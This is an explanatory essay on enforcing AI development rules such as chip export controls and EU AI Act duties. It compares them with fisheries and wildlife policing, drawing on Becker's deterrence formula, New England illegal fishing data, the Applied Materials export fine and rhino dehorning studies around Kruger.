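# Enforcing AI development norms: what fisheries and wildlife policing show

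## Why compare AI rules with fishing and hunting rules?

An AI development norm is a legal or voluntary rule on how developers train, test and release artificial intelligence, or on who may supply them with chips. Several such norms had the force of law by December 2026, but the means of enforcing them were newer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines enforcement as a regulator's capacity to prevent violations of rules or respond to them. In the European Union, that capacity was then a few months old. The AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

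Fisheries agencies and wildlife reserves have done comparable work for decades. They police many scattered people who earn money by breaking rules where nobody is watching, usually with too few boats or rangers. Some of their methods have worked, some have failed, and researchers have studied both. How much of that experience applies to AI is still unclear and depends on what the three policing problems have in common.

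### A trawler, a poacher and a company that rents chips

A trawler's owner may hold a quota, a fixed tonnage of cod that the boat may land in a year. Catch quotas spread after coastal states took control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles in the late 1970s. Hannesson (2023), in *Fisheries management*, explains that limiting the total catch from a stock requires control over the boats that fish it. If the trawler fills its quota with two months of the season left, the skipper can tie up, or can keep fishing and either land the surplus at night or log it as another species. The surplus sells as well as the legal catch. Officials use the term illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing for these evasions, and for fishing in closed waters or without a licence. Economists were slow to study enforcement, and *Sketching a Model on Fisheries Enforcement and Compliance* (2023) observes that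 most writing on fisheries management assumes it is perfect and costs nothing.

A poacher has no quota to exceed, because the whole act is illegal. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes poachers who enter African parks to kill elephants for their tusks, and wardens who must choose which routes to patrol with limited means. A trawler's owner has a licence to lose, a registered boat and a home port, but a poacher on foot may have none of these, so a warden can make fewer threats.

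The AI case is a Chinese company that wants to train a large model. It needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. American export law bars the company from buying the best chips made by Nvidia, the leading supplier. Until recently, it could still rent time on them, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

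The US Commerce Department restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. To prevent some obvious forms of evasion, the rule counts linked data centres together and looks at where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in another country. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that much of the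 checking falls to private firms, with data centres, chip foundries and exporters required to investigate who owns their customers.

### Private gain, shared loss

Economists developed one of their first clear accounts of why such rules are needed by studying fishing. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to fish in the sea being common property. New boats keep arriving until the fishery earns no surplus above the cost of fishing.

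The better-known version, from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), concerns herdsmen on a shared pasture, each deciding whether to add an animal. The owner keeps all the proceeds from the animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and one more cow brings its owner a profit of 1 but does 3 units of damage to the pasture. The owner's share of the damage is 0.3, so he gains 0.7 overall, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 3. In general, with *n* users, a private gain *g* and a total damage *d*, an individual benefits from taking more whenever *g* is greater than *d*/*n*, but the group benefits only when *g* is greater than *d*. The gap between these two thresholds widens as the number of users grows.

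The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often escape the logic Hardin thought remorseless. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises her 1990 study as finding that the resources Hardin had in mind are rarely open to everyone. Bounded communities govern them by their own rules, and some inshore fisheries, pastures and irrigation districts have lasted that way for centuries. UN News (2025) reports that over 90 per cent of stocks are fished sustainably on the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, against 35 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. This gap shows that depletion is avoidable, but it doesn't measure the effect of enforcement, because the regions also differ in wealth and species.

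Enforcement is only part of the problem. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that 37.6 per cent of the world's fish stocks are overfished. In it, Manuel Barange of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization warns against simply blaming illegal fishing and says the biggest problem is insufficient management. A fleet that obeys a quota set too high will still deplete the stock. The same is presumably true of AI, where perfect compliance with a weak testing rule would leave the danger about the same.

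AI developers face similar incentives. A developer that skips some testing reaches the market earlier and keeps the revenue, but if its model then helps someone mount a cyberattack, most of the victims are other people. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that departing from a safety protocol can be rational for each developer even though everyone ends up worse off, but it gives only informal arguments for some of the conditions this requires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that countries may free-ride too, by signing a safety agreement and carrying on in secret.

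The comparison is imperfect. Economists reserve the term "common-pool resource" for resources, such as fish, where one person's use leaves less for others. A careless AI release is more like pollution, because it adds a risk for everybody rather than using up a shared stock. Fish stocks also decline slowly enough for an agency to notice and tighten the quota, while a single developer could cause a serious AI accident with little warning. A level of compliance that would save a cod stock might therefore be too low for the gravest AI risks.

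### What there is to enforce

Regulators are drawn to compute because it is physical. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control it more easily than data or algorithms. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which are hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold chips from particular buyers. Chips and their use can be counted. Very few companies make the chips. Regulators often rely on these properties to set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible.

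Rules on compute mostly apply before a model exists. Other norms concern deployment, or making a model available for use. A developer can deploy a model as a service, keeping it on computers under its own control, or publish its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. In a January 2025 rule, the US government planned to control the export of some weights, but it announced within months that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 regulation deleted the category for model weights.

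Five norms could need enforcing. Their legal standing in December 2026 depends on the place:

- Limits on who gets chips are law in the United States. Some even take the form of a quota: conditions for licensed sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, capped shipments of a chip at half the volume sold for use in the United States.
- Reporting of large training runs is law in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold, or once they know that it will. The United States had a reporting duty under an executive order of 2023, which lapsed with the change of government.
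- Safety testing is law in the EU for the most capable models, whose developers must evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. In the United States, testing before release is formally voluntary.
- Published safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out the dangers it will test for and its planned response, are law in California, with other states to follow in 2027. Where no such law applies they are a voluntary promise.
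- Incident reports, which tell a regulator about serious harm or a near miss, are law in California and in the EU, where the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists them among the duties for the most capable models.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

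Chip limits look most like fishing rules, since inspectors can count both chips and fish. Under the other norms, a developer is expected to do something properly and report it truthfully. That report is closer to a skipper's logbook, which an inspector needs an independent record to check.

### Earlier analogies

People looked to other fields for guidance before fishing. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes capping the compute available for high-stakes training runs and issuing tradable permits within that cap. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits, and random audits with escalating penalties would deter cheating. Christoph concedes that compute is not itself harm, and that developers might split up their work to stay under the threshold.

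The other main model is nuclear control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that arms inspectors have managed before. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction with the way states account for nuclear material. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a question posted on an online forum, asks for more precedents for such a registry and lists firearms, cars and real estate alongside fissile material. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on bank monitoring, drug safety and aviation for ways to supervise models already in use.

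Little has been written comparing AI enforcement with fisheries and wildlife enforcement. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies Ostrom's ideas to AI, but it covers how communities might own and run AI together, not how to catch cheats. Any claim that a method used by fisheries patrols will also work for an AI regulator is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of evidence. Fisheries and wildlife enforcement offers long experience with large numbers of private offenders, which nuclear treaties mostly do not.

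### Five features to compare

Enforcers first need to be able to see the activity. Trawlers work out of sight of land, but many carry transponders that broadcast their position, and satellites can find ships that switch the signal off, though they may still miss small wooden boats, according to a Mongabay analysis of marine reserves. A poacher on foot is much harder to detect. Large data centres are conspicuous, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, lists their server racks, cooling equipment and heat as signs. It is harder to establish what the chips are computing. Heim and colleagues note that a data centre's operator can see how many chips a customer uses, when, and with how much internet traffic, and that training a model tends to leave a different pattern from running one. Neither the physical signs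 nor the usage data show whether a safety test was honest.

The number of developers to police also matters. Only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, exist at any time, so a regulator can know them all by name, while no fisheries agency knows every boat. There are more developers further from the frontier, where useful models can take much less compute to train. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4, and the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Open-weight models add anyone with suitable hardware to the people a regulator may have to police.

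A large number of actors is easier to police if they all have to pass through the same place, because inspectors can wait there instead of searching for them. Fishing boats must eventually land their catch, and an international agreement on port controls lets countries refuse entry or services to a vessel they suspect. For AI, the equivalent control points are cloud providers and chip factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen plants able to make advanced chips as of 2023. A wildlife reserve with an open boundary has no such control point, though poached ivory still has to travel to a buyer.

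The incentive to cheat can be far larger in AI than in fishing. A fisher who takes extra cod gains only what the cod sells for. In the chip trade, Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a single Chinese company, Megaspeed, for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. A frontier developer that cheats may gain a lead over its rivals, and no regulator can easily put a dollar value on that lead when setting a fine.

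Last, harm to wildlife and harm from AI both vary in how reversible they are. Mongabay reports that fish can recover measurably within a few years in a reserve with even light monitoring. Elephants breed slowly, so a herd takes much longer. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs as a service, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Heim and colleagues accept that penalties after the event are enough for many AI harms, and reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate. By that standard a fine, the ordinary tool of a fisheries agency, suits a late incident report much better than the publication of dangerous weights.

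## When is breaking the rule worth the risk?

A fine deters people only if they expect it to cost them more than they gain from the offence. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the economist Gary Becker sets out the standard model of this choice, which first appeared in 1968. He assumes that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, and that they break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from the best legal use of their time and money.

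### The formula

Call the gain from breaking a rule *g*, measured against what the offender would have earned by obeying it. Call the chance of punishment *p* and the penalty *f*. Becker converts every penalty into money, so a prison term costs the prisoner the lost earnings plus whatever value he or she puts on the lost freedom. An offender who escapes punishment keeps *g*, and one who doesn't ends up with *g* − *f*. Over many offences the average result is *g* − *p* × *f*, so cheating pays whenever

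*g* > *p* × *f*

The product on the right is the expected penalty. When it is larger than the gain, a calculating offender obeys. This is deterrence in the strict sense, meaning compliance out of fear of detection and punishment.

This version assumes a risk-neutral offender, to whom a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of $100. Becker's full version drops that assumption by replacing money with utility, *U*, the satisfaction a person gets from a given sum. The offence then has an expected utility of *p* × *U*(*g* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*g*). To cautious people, a loss ten times as large is more than ten times as bad, so the same expected penalty deters them more than it deters a gambler.

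The chance that an offence is punished is *p* = *q* × *r*, where *q* is the chance that an inspector detects it and *r* is the chance that a prosecutor or court punishes it once detected. If inspectors detect half of all offences and half of those lead to punishment, only a quarter of offences are punished.

When *p* is low, penalties must be very heavy, because *f* has to exceed *g*/*p*. *Combating Rhino Horn Trafficking* estimates that poachers entered South Africa's Kruger National Park about 4,300 times in 2014 and that rangers made 174 arrests, a 4 per cent chance of arrest per entry. To deter a risk-neutral poacher, a penalty would have to be 25 times the gain from one entry, and more if some of those arrested went free.

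### A fishing trip in New England

King and Sutinen (2010) studied illegal fishing for groundfish, the cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling species that trawlers catch off the north-eastern United States. In *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, they used enforcement records and a 2007 survey of fishers, managers, scientists and enforcement officials to estimate that 12 to 24 per cent of the catch was illegal, up from 6 to 14 per cent in the 1980s.

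A mid-sized trawler could expect to earn an extra $5,500 per trip by fishing illegally. The chance of detection was 32.5 per cent, and a detected violation had a 33.1 per cent chance of ending in a penalty, so the chance of a penalty, *p*, was 0.325 × 0.331, or 10.8 per cent. The average penalty was nominally $20,455, but offenders settled for 53 per cent of it, about $10,841. The expected penalty was therefore $1,166 per trip, and an illegal trip left the skipper $4,334 better off on average.

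A skipper who cheated on every trip would pay a penalty about once in nine trips. By then the illegal fish would have brought in about $51,000, and the penalty would be less than $11,000.

The same figures show what would have removed the profit. With the chance of punishment unchanged, the settled penalty would have had to rise to about $51,000, which at the usual discount means about $96,000 on paper. With the penalty unchanged, the chance of punishment would have had to rise from 10.8 to about 51 per cent. That second target is harder to hit than it looks, because the agency can't reach it by improving only detection or only prosecution:

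| Change | Chance of punishment | Penalty paid | Expected penalty (gain: $5,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | $10,841 | $1,166 |
| Offenders pay penalties in full | 10.8% | $20,455 | $2,200 |
| Prosecutors punish every detected violation | 32.5% | $10,841 | $3,523 |
| Inspectors detect every violation | 33.1% | $10,841 | $3,588 |
| Inspectors detect every violation and offenders pay in full | 33.1% | $20,455 | $6,771 |

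Even if cameras on every deck had caught every violation, illegal fishing would still have been profitable, because two-thirds of detected violations led to no penalty. The same could happen with AI rules if a regulator tracked every chip but seldom brought a case, which would mean a high *q* and a low *p*.

### Better detection or bigger penalties?

A 10 per cent rise in either *p* or *f* raises the expected penalty by 10 per cent, so both deter a risk-neutral offender equally. But raising *p* takes more police, judges and juries, while a larger fine only moves more money from the offender to the state. Taken literally, the model implies that the government should catch almost nobody and impose ruinous fines on those it does catch. Becker saw reasons not to go that far, since judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and early studies of seven serious crimes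 in the United States suggested that offenders responded more to *p* than to *f*. In Becker's framework, that pattern implies that offenders like risk.

Research on elephant and rhino poaching in Zambia's Luangwa Valley also supports putting effort into detection. The valley lost about three-quarters of its 100,000 elephants between 1972 and the mid-1980s, when ivory prices were high. Milner-Gulland and Leader-Williams modelled a poacher's decision under the conditions of the time and concluded that the detection rate was probably the main influence on the amount of poaching. Keane (2010), in *Understanding rule-breaking behaviour in conservation*, summarises the research as showing that harsher punishment deterred poachers less than extra effort to detect and prosecute them.

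Becker's simple formula doesn't yield this result by itself. A liking for risk would explain it, and so would the fact that a captured poacher usually loses more than the sentence takes, because rangers also seize the tusks. Suppose a haul is worth $1,000, the fine is $500 and the chance of capture is 10 per cent. The expected loss is 10 per cent of $1,500, or $150. Doubling the fine raises it to $200, but doubling the chance of capture raises it to $300, because the poacher is then twice as likely to lose the ivory as well. A chip smuggler is in the same position if customs officers may seize the shipment.

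In the models, a penalty that grows with the number of trophies also did better than a fixed one. In a made-up example, a gang makes $50 on each tusk and has a 10 per cent chance of capture. A fixed fine of $1,000 costs it $100 on average, however many tusks it carries. Two tusks cover that cost and every further tusk is profit, so the gang has a reason to kill as many elephants as it can. A fine of $600 per tusk costs $60 on average for each one, so the gang can expect to lose money however many it takes. *Post-Crackdown Effectiveness of Field-Based Forest Law Enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon* uses the same reasoning for illegal clearing, with both the profit and the fine counted per hectare. Duffy and St John (2013), in *Poverty, Poaching and Trafficking*, add that the advantage of a variable penalty in Luangwa was theoretical, and that the probability of capture still mattered to the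 poacher's decision.

Neither approach would have been enough against the gangs. According to Keane, hunting paid so well that only unrealistic increases in enforcement would have reduced poaching to an acceptable level. *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures on conservation* interprets the models as implying that penalties would have had to rise exponentially to offset the gangs' profits. But Milner-Gulland and Leader-Williams thought that fairly small penalties could easily deter local hunters. A single level of penalty would therefore have been too harsh for local hunters or too weak for the gangs.

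Evidence from fisheries also leans towards detection, though the results are mixed. Among the studies Keane reviews, lobster fishers in Massachusetts complied more when they thought detection more likely, and in Quebec the probability of detection influenced offences more than the severity of punishment did. But in the New England groundfish fishery, poor stocks and high prices best explained a fall in compliance between 1982 and 1988, and enforcement had a negligible effect. The models can't settle whether more patrols reduce poaching in practice, so that question needs field data.

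Larger fines can also fail to reduce cheating because inspectors may respond by checking less often. Keane describes a result by the political scientist George Tsebelis, who treated enforcement as a game in which an inspector chooses whether to check and a fisher chooses whether to cheat. If the inspector always checked, nobody would cheat and the checks would waste money, but if the inspector never checked, everyone would cheat. The inspector therefore ends up checking some of the time, and the fisher cheats some of the time. The fisher is indifferent between cheating and obeying when the chance of a check equals *g*/*f*. If the government doubles *f*, the inspector can check half as often and leave the fisher just as indifferent. Cheating stays as common as it was, and the only change is that the agency spends less on checking. Keane warns that such results depend on the exact rules of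 the game, but an agency that has just won the power to impose larger fines might well be tempted to cut back on inspections.

### The Applied Materials fine

A recent AI-related case shows how the formula applies to a large company. The American firm Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which chip factories need, and one of its big customers was SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. In December 2020, the US government put SMIC on its Entity List, so anyone sending it American goods needed a licence. Applied Materials began building the machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to SMIC without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, counted 54 illegal shipments and two attempts, worth about $126 million in total (*Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials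 Korea*, 2026). In February 2026, the company agreed to pay $252 million, which was twice the value of the transactions and, according to BIS (2026), the legal maximum.

Whether a fine of twice the value of the goods deters an exporter depends on the profit margin and the chance of punishment. Such a fine grows with the size of the shipment, an approach that Luangwa's models support. If Applied Materials had made a 30 per cent profit on the machines, which is an assumed figure and not an estimate, it would have gained about $38 million. The $252 million fine would deter only if the chance of punishment was above 15 per cent, because only then would the expected fine exceed the gain. For any exporter that faces this maximum fine, the threshold is half the profit margin, whatever the size of the shipment. A smuggler who sells each chip for twice what it cost has a margin of 50 per cent, so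 the chance of punishment would need to be above 25 per cent.

Delay raises the threshold. The illegal shipments ran from March 2021 to June 2022, and the fine came about four years later. A company that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year would value a $252 million fine four years away at about $172 million, which would raise the threshold from 15 to 22 per cent. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* explains that criminologists count speed as one of three elements of deterrence, along with certainty and severity. Long delays may be hard to avoid in export cases. A lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) says most investigations take years to develop.

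The gain may also have been much larger than the profit on 54 machines. According to the order, losing the implanter business would have cost Applied Materials $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost it more than $1 billion a year. Competitors were offering SMIC immediate delivery. At the same assumed margin, one year of SMIC's total business was worth over $300 million in profit. If managers believed they risked losing all of it, even certain punishment would not have deterred them.

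Besides the fine, Applied Materials has to complete two audits of its export controls, and the employees and executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it. Under the order, the ban takes effect only if the company fails to pay or to complete the audits on time. Losing its export privileges would hurt the company far more than the $252 million fine, because it earned about 90 per cent of its $25.8 billion revenue abroad. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action, according to TrendForce.

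Nobody knows whether the real chance of punishment is above 15 per cent, because there is no count of the violations that BIS missed. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 53 administrative cases, 65 criminal convictions and 1,840 checks on buyers in the 2025 fiscal year. Penalties have grown much faster than indictments. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while indictments rose from 112 to 162. If Luangwa is any guide, adding investigators would deter more violations than raising fines. Gerut reports that the administration has asked for enough staff in 2027 to double the export-control workforce.

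### What the formula leaves out

People respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. In the New England survey, fishers thought 42 per cent of fishing violations were detected, while enforcement staff estimated 24 per cent (Lenfest Ocean Program, *New England Fisheries Enforcement*, 2009). If the staff were right, the fishers' overestimate helped the agency, but not much, because even at 42 per cent the expected penalty is only about $1,500, against a gain of $5,500. Chip smugglers may instead underestimate the risk. In one American case, prosecutors allege that a defendant reassured a partner that nobody could use their conversation as evidence, in text messages that are now in the court file.

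The usual reply is that *p* should stand for the chance as the offender sees it, and the formula then works as before. This is reasonable, but it means an agency has to publicise its inspections, because unpublicised ones deter only the people inspected. This definition also makes the formula harder to test, since researchers have to ask people about their beliefs, and rule-breakers have good reason not to answer.

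Some offenders don't know they are breaking a rule. Most groups surveyed in New England thought that about half of violations, or more, were accidental. Applied Materials believed that the work done in Korea made its machines foreign products that the licensing rules didn't cover. BIS called this a misunderstanding of the law, and the company did apply for more than 100 licences to supply SMIC during the same period. A larger fine does little to prevent honest mistakes, though it gives companies a reason to pay for better legal advice. It may also make them less willing to accept a convenient reading of the rules when a billion-dollar customer is threatening to leave.

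A more serious difficulty is that many people obey even though cheating pays. King and Sutinen's figures imply that every skipper in the fishery stood to gain from fishing illegally. Yet fishers guessed that only 16 per cent of them did so routinely, and enforcement staff put the figure at 35 per cent. The Lenfest Ocean Program attributes most compliance to moral obligation and social pressure. Money may not explain the offences either. Duffy and St John cite a wildlife scheme in part of the Luangwa Valley that failed partly because its designers overlooked how much being a hunter mattered in local family life.

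Economists answer by adding a term, *m*, for the sum a person would give up to avoid doing wrong or losing the respect of neighbours. Cheating is then worthwhile only when *g* is greater than *p* × *f* + *m*. But because nobody can measure *m* independently, the expanded formula can explain any behaviour after the event. The better defence of the formula is that it describes the people who do most of the damage. In New England, a minority of chronic violators took most of the illegal catch, and they were responding to clear profits and a low risk of punishment. King and Sutinen therefore want the heaviest penalties aimed at frequent offenders. They also found that moral restraint was weakening because many fishers thought the rules arbitrary and unfair, so fairness matters to enforcement too. Keane's review finds the statistical evidence for such motives weak. One study of British fishers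 linked compliance to a sense of fairness, but a later one failed to reproduce the result and found that economic incentives dominated.

Finally, a fine can't take more than the offender has. If a company's assets are worth *w*, any fine above *w* has the same effect as a fine of *w*, so no fine will deter the company when *g* is greater than *p* × *w*. This matters a great deal for chip diversion, the movement of export-controlled AI chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them, because smugglers often work through front companies that can go bankrupt. For example, prosecutors in Florida described a fake property firm in Tampa that helped send 400 Nvidia chips to China.

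Large developers can pay fines, but the law caps the amount. A developer that gained more than the EU's maximum fine by skipping a safety test would profit even if it were certain to be fined. The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market is a stronger threat to such a company than the fine.

Governments can also impose penalties other than fines. King and Sutinen recommend criminal penalties and the loss of all fishing rights for certain violations. American export cases already involve prison and confiscation: the convictions of 2025 brought a total of 2,668 months of imprisonment, and prosecutors in the Florida case are seeking the forfeiture of 50 advanced chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China. The defendant, who has pleaded not guilty,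 faces up to 20 years in prison. But the threat of prison works only against people whom American police can arrest. If a buyer stays in China, the main thing that enforcement can take from them is the chips.

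## Do patrols reduce poaching, or does removing the prize work better?

If offenders weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty, an agency can deter them by changing either one. Most wildlife agencies try to raise the expected penalty by catching more poachers. Some rhino reserves also reduce the gain by sawing off the rhinos' horns. A group of neighbouring reserves in southern Africa did both over the same seven years, so researchers could compare their effects.

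### Eleven reserves around Kruger

Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*, gathered quarterly records from 11 reserves in the Greater Kruger area, including Kruger National Park. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there between 2017 and 2023, about 6.5 per cent of the population each year. From 2017 to 2021, the reserves spent roughly $74 million on protection, or $3,120 a year for each living rhino. This protection included more than 500 rangers on duty at any time, 671 cameras and 47 tracking dogs, and it helped lead to over 700 arrests.

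The researchers first compared poaching rates with how intensively each reserve used 11 measures: dehorning and ten forms of enforcement. They found no statistical evidence that any of the ten reduced poaching. Dehorning every rhino in a reserve cut poaching by about 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 57 to 87 per cent. (Given the model and the data, the true figure has a 95 per cent chance of lying in that range.)

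Managers chose their own measures, which weakens this comparison. A reserve that is losing many rhinos will probably hire more rangers, so rangers and poaching can rise together even if the rangers help. The second test avoids much of this problem. It uses seven reserves that dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two, but at different times: two in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. The researchers estimated the trend in poaching before dehorning, then looked for a sudden drop when it took place and a change in the trend afterwards.

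The staggered dehorning dates help rule out other causes. If the price of horn had collapsed in early 2019, for example, poaching should have fallen everywhere at once, including in the reserves that still had horned rhinos. Instead, it fell in each reserve after that reserve's own dehorning date, and none of the other measures changed abruptly at those times. The estimated reduction was 78 per cent, with a wide credible interval of 38 to 92 per cent.

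Dehorning was also cheap. The reserves dehorned 2,284 rhinos at about $570 per operation, using 1.2 per cent of the protection budget. Kuiper and colleagues estimate that this saved between 70 and 134 rhinos in the first 12 months, at a median cost of $7,133 per rhino saved. Poachers also entered the reserves less often afterwards, which suggests that they knew the horns were gone.

The finding on enforcement is much less certain than the finding on dehorning. The credible intervals for all ten enforcement measures included some benefit, and the data may have been too sparse to reveal it. Reserves that spent more in total had slightly less poaching. Every reserve had some protection, so the study can't show what would have happened without rangers. Kuiper and colleagues expect that poachers would have kept targeting dehorned rhinos for their horn stumps.

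They suggest several reasons why 700 arrests might have deterred so few people. Poverty supplied the gangs with new recruits, corrupt staff told poachers where the rangers and cameras were, and arrested poachers often got bail or escaped punishment. Courts can also be very slow. SAnews' *SANParks welcomes guilty verdict in decade-long rhino poaching case* (2026) reports that a former regional ranger at Kruger was convicted in October 2026 of illegally hunting a rhino, after about ten years of proceedings. Dehorning avoids most of these problems because it removes the horn before any crime takes place, and corrupt staff can't reverse that by tipping off a gang.

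### What a stump is worth

Dehorning removes only part of the prize. Vets have to cut above the growth plate, which leaves 5 to 15 centimetres of horn. The horn also grows back, so they repeat the operation about every 18 months. Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos during the study. Of these, 107 died in Kruger National Park in 2022 and 2023, when only 50 to 55 per cent of its rhinos had been dehorned in the previous 18 months.

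A small extension of Becker's formula shows why partial coverage is a problem. Let *V* be the value of a full horn, *s* the fraction of that value left in a stump, and *h* the share of rhinos that still have horns. Let *c* be the cost of a poaching trip, including the expected penalty. If poachers can't choose which rhino they will find, a trip pays when

*V* × (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*) > *c*

In a made-up example, a full horn is worth $10,000, a stump is worth a tenth of that and a trip costs $4,000. If all the rhinos have horns, a trip earns a profit of $6,000. If none do, it loses $3,000. With half of them dehorned, the average haul is worth $5,500, so the trip still pays. The reserve would have to dehorn more than two-thirds of its rhinos before poaching became unprofitable. Dehorning also needs some enforcement behind it, because if a trip cost only $500, poachers could make money from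 stumps alone.

The evidence from Kruger fits this account. Poachers there killed horned and dehorned rhinos at similar rates, as one would expect if gangs that have already risked entering the park shoot any rhino they find. The park's overall poaching rate still fell from 7.5 to 3.4 per cent a year. Kuiper and colleagues add that Kruger is easy to reach from Mozambique, where gangs may be more willing to kill a rhino for the stump of its horn and less able to move elsewhere.

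Across all the reserves in the study, a horned rhino had a 13 per cent chance of being killed in a given year, compared with 0.6 per cent for a dehorned one. Given the similar rates within Kruger, part of that gap probably comes from differences between reserves and between years rather than from the horn itself.

Later evidence suggests the stumps still attract poachers. The University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* describes poaching for stumps and regrowth as a growing challenge in 2024 and 2025. Carnie (2026), in *Rhino killers shift their sights back to Kruger National Park*, reports that Kruger lost 175 rhinos in 2025, up from 88 in 2024. These totals don't separate horned animals from dehorned ones, so they don't show how much of the increase came from killing for stumps.

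The increase may also be displacement, in which offenders move to a place that is easier or more profitable. Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, in KwaZulu-Natal, began dehorning its rhinos in April 2024. Its losses fell from 198 in 2024 to 63 in 2025, according to Save the Rhino's *352 rhinos illegally killed in South Africa in 2025*. Conservation sources told Carnie that the gangs had moved to Kruger. But Hluhluwe-iMfolozi lost 135 fewer rhinos and Kruger lost 87 more, so even if displacement explains all of Kruger's increase, the two parks together lost 48 fewer. That decline can't all be credited to dehorning, because Hluhluwe-iMfolozi also added cameras and sensors and tested its staff for corruption.

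Bega (2026) reports in *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* that poachers killed 230 rhinos nationally from January to August 2026, down from 248 in the same months of 2025. Of these, 114 were killed in Kruger, already more than in the whole of 2024. In *Dehorning Rhinos Tips the Balance Against Poaching*, an article on allAfrica, the researchers themselves call dehorning a very effective but short-term solution.

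### Two parks where patrols seem to have helped

Evidence from elsewhere is more favorable to patrols. *Effective Enforcement in a Conservation Area* (Hilborn et al., 2006) examines 50 years of records from Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. After enforcement collapsed in 1977, poaching rose sharply and many species declined. Budgets and patrols grew again from the mid-1980s, and the park's buffalo, elephants and rhinos began to recover.

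The timing is suggestive, but other things changed too. In their letter *Wildlife Population Increases in Serengeti National Park*, Young, Gerber and D'Agrosa (2007) objected that the buffalo might have been recovering from a drought, and that their numbers had also grown between 1985 and 1993, when patrols were still few. In a reply printed with it, Hilborn and two co-authors estimated that poaching after 1977 had killed 15 per cent of the buffalo, 30 per cent of the elephants and 58 per cent of the rhinos each year. A buffalo population grows by at most 8 per cent a year, so the herds could not have recovered unless poaching had fallen a great deal.

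This is a good argument that poaching fell, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to patrols. Hilborn and colleagues accepted that international trade bans had probably lowered the price of ivory and rhino horn and made poaching less profitable. So the fall in elephant and rhino poaching in the Serengeti may partly be another example of the effect of a smaller prize. The buffalo are better evidence for patrols, since bans on ivory and horn would not have lowered the value of their meat.

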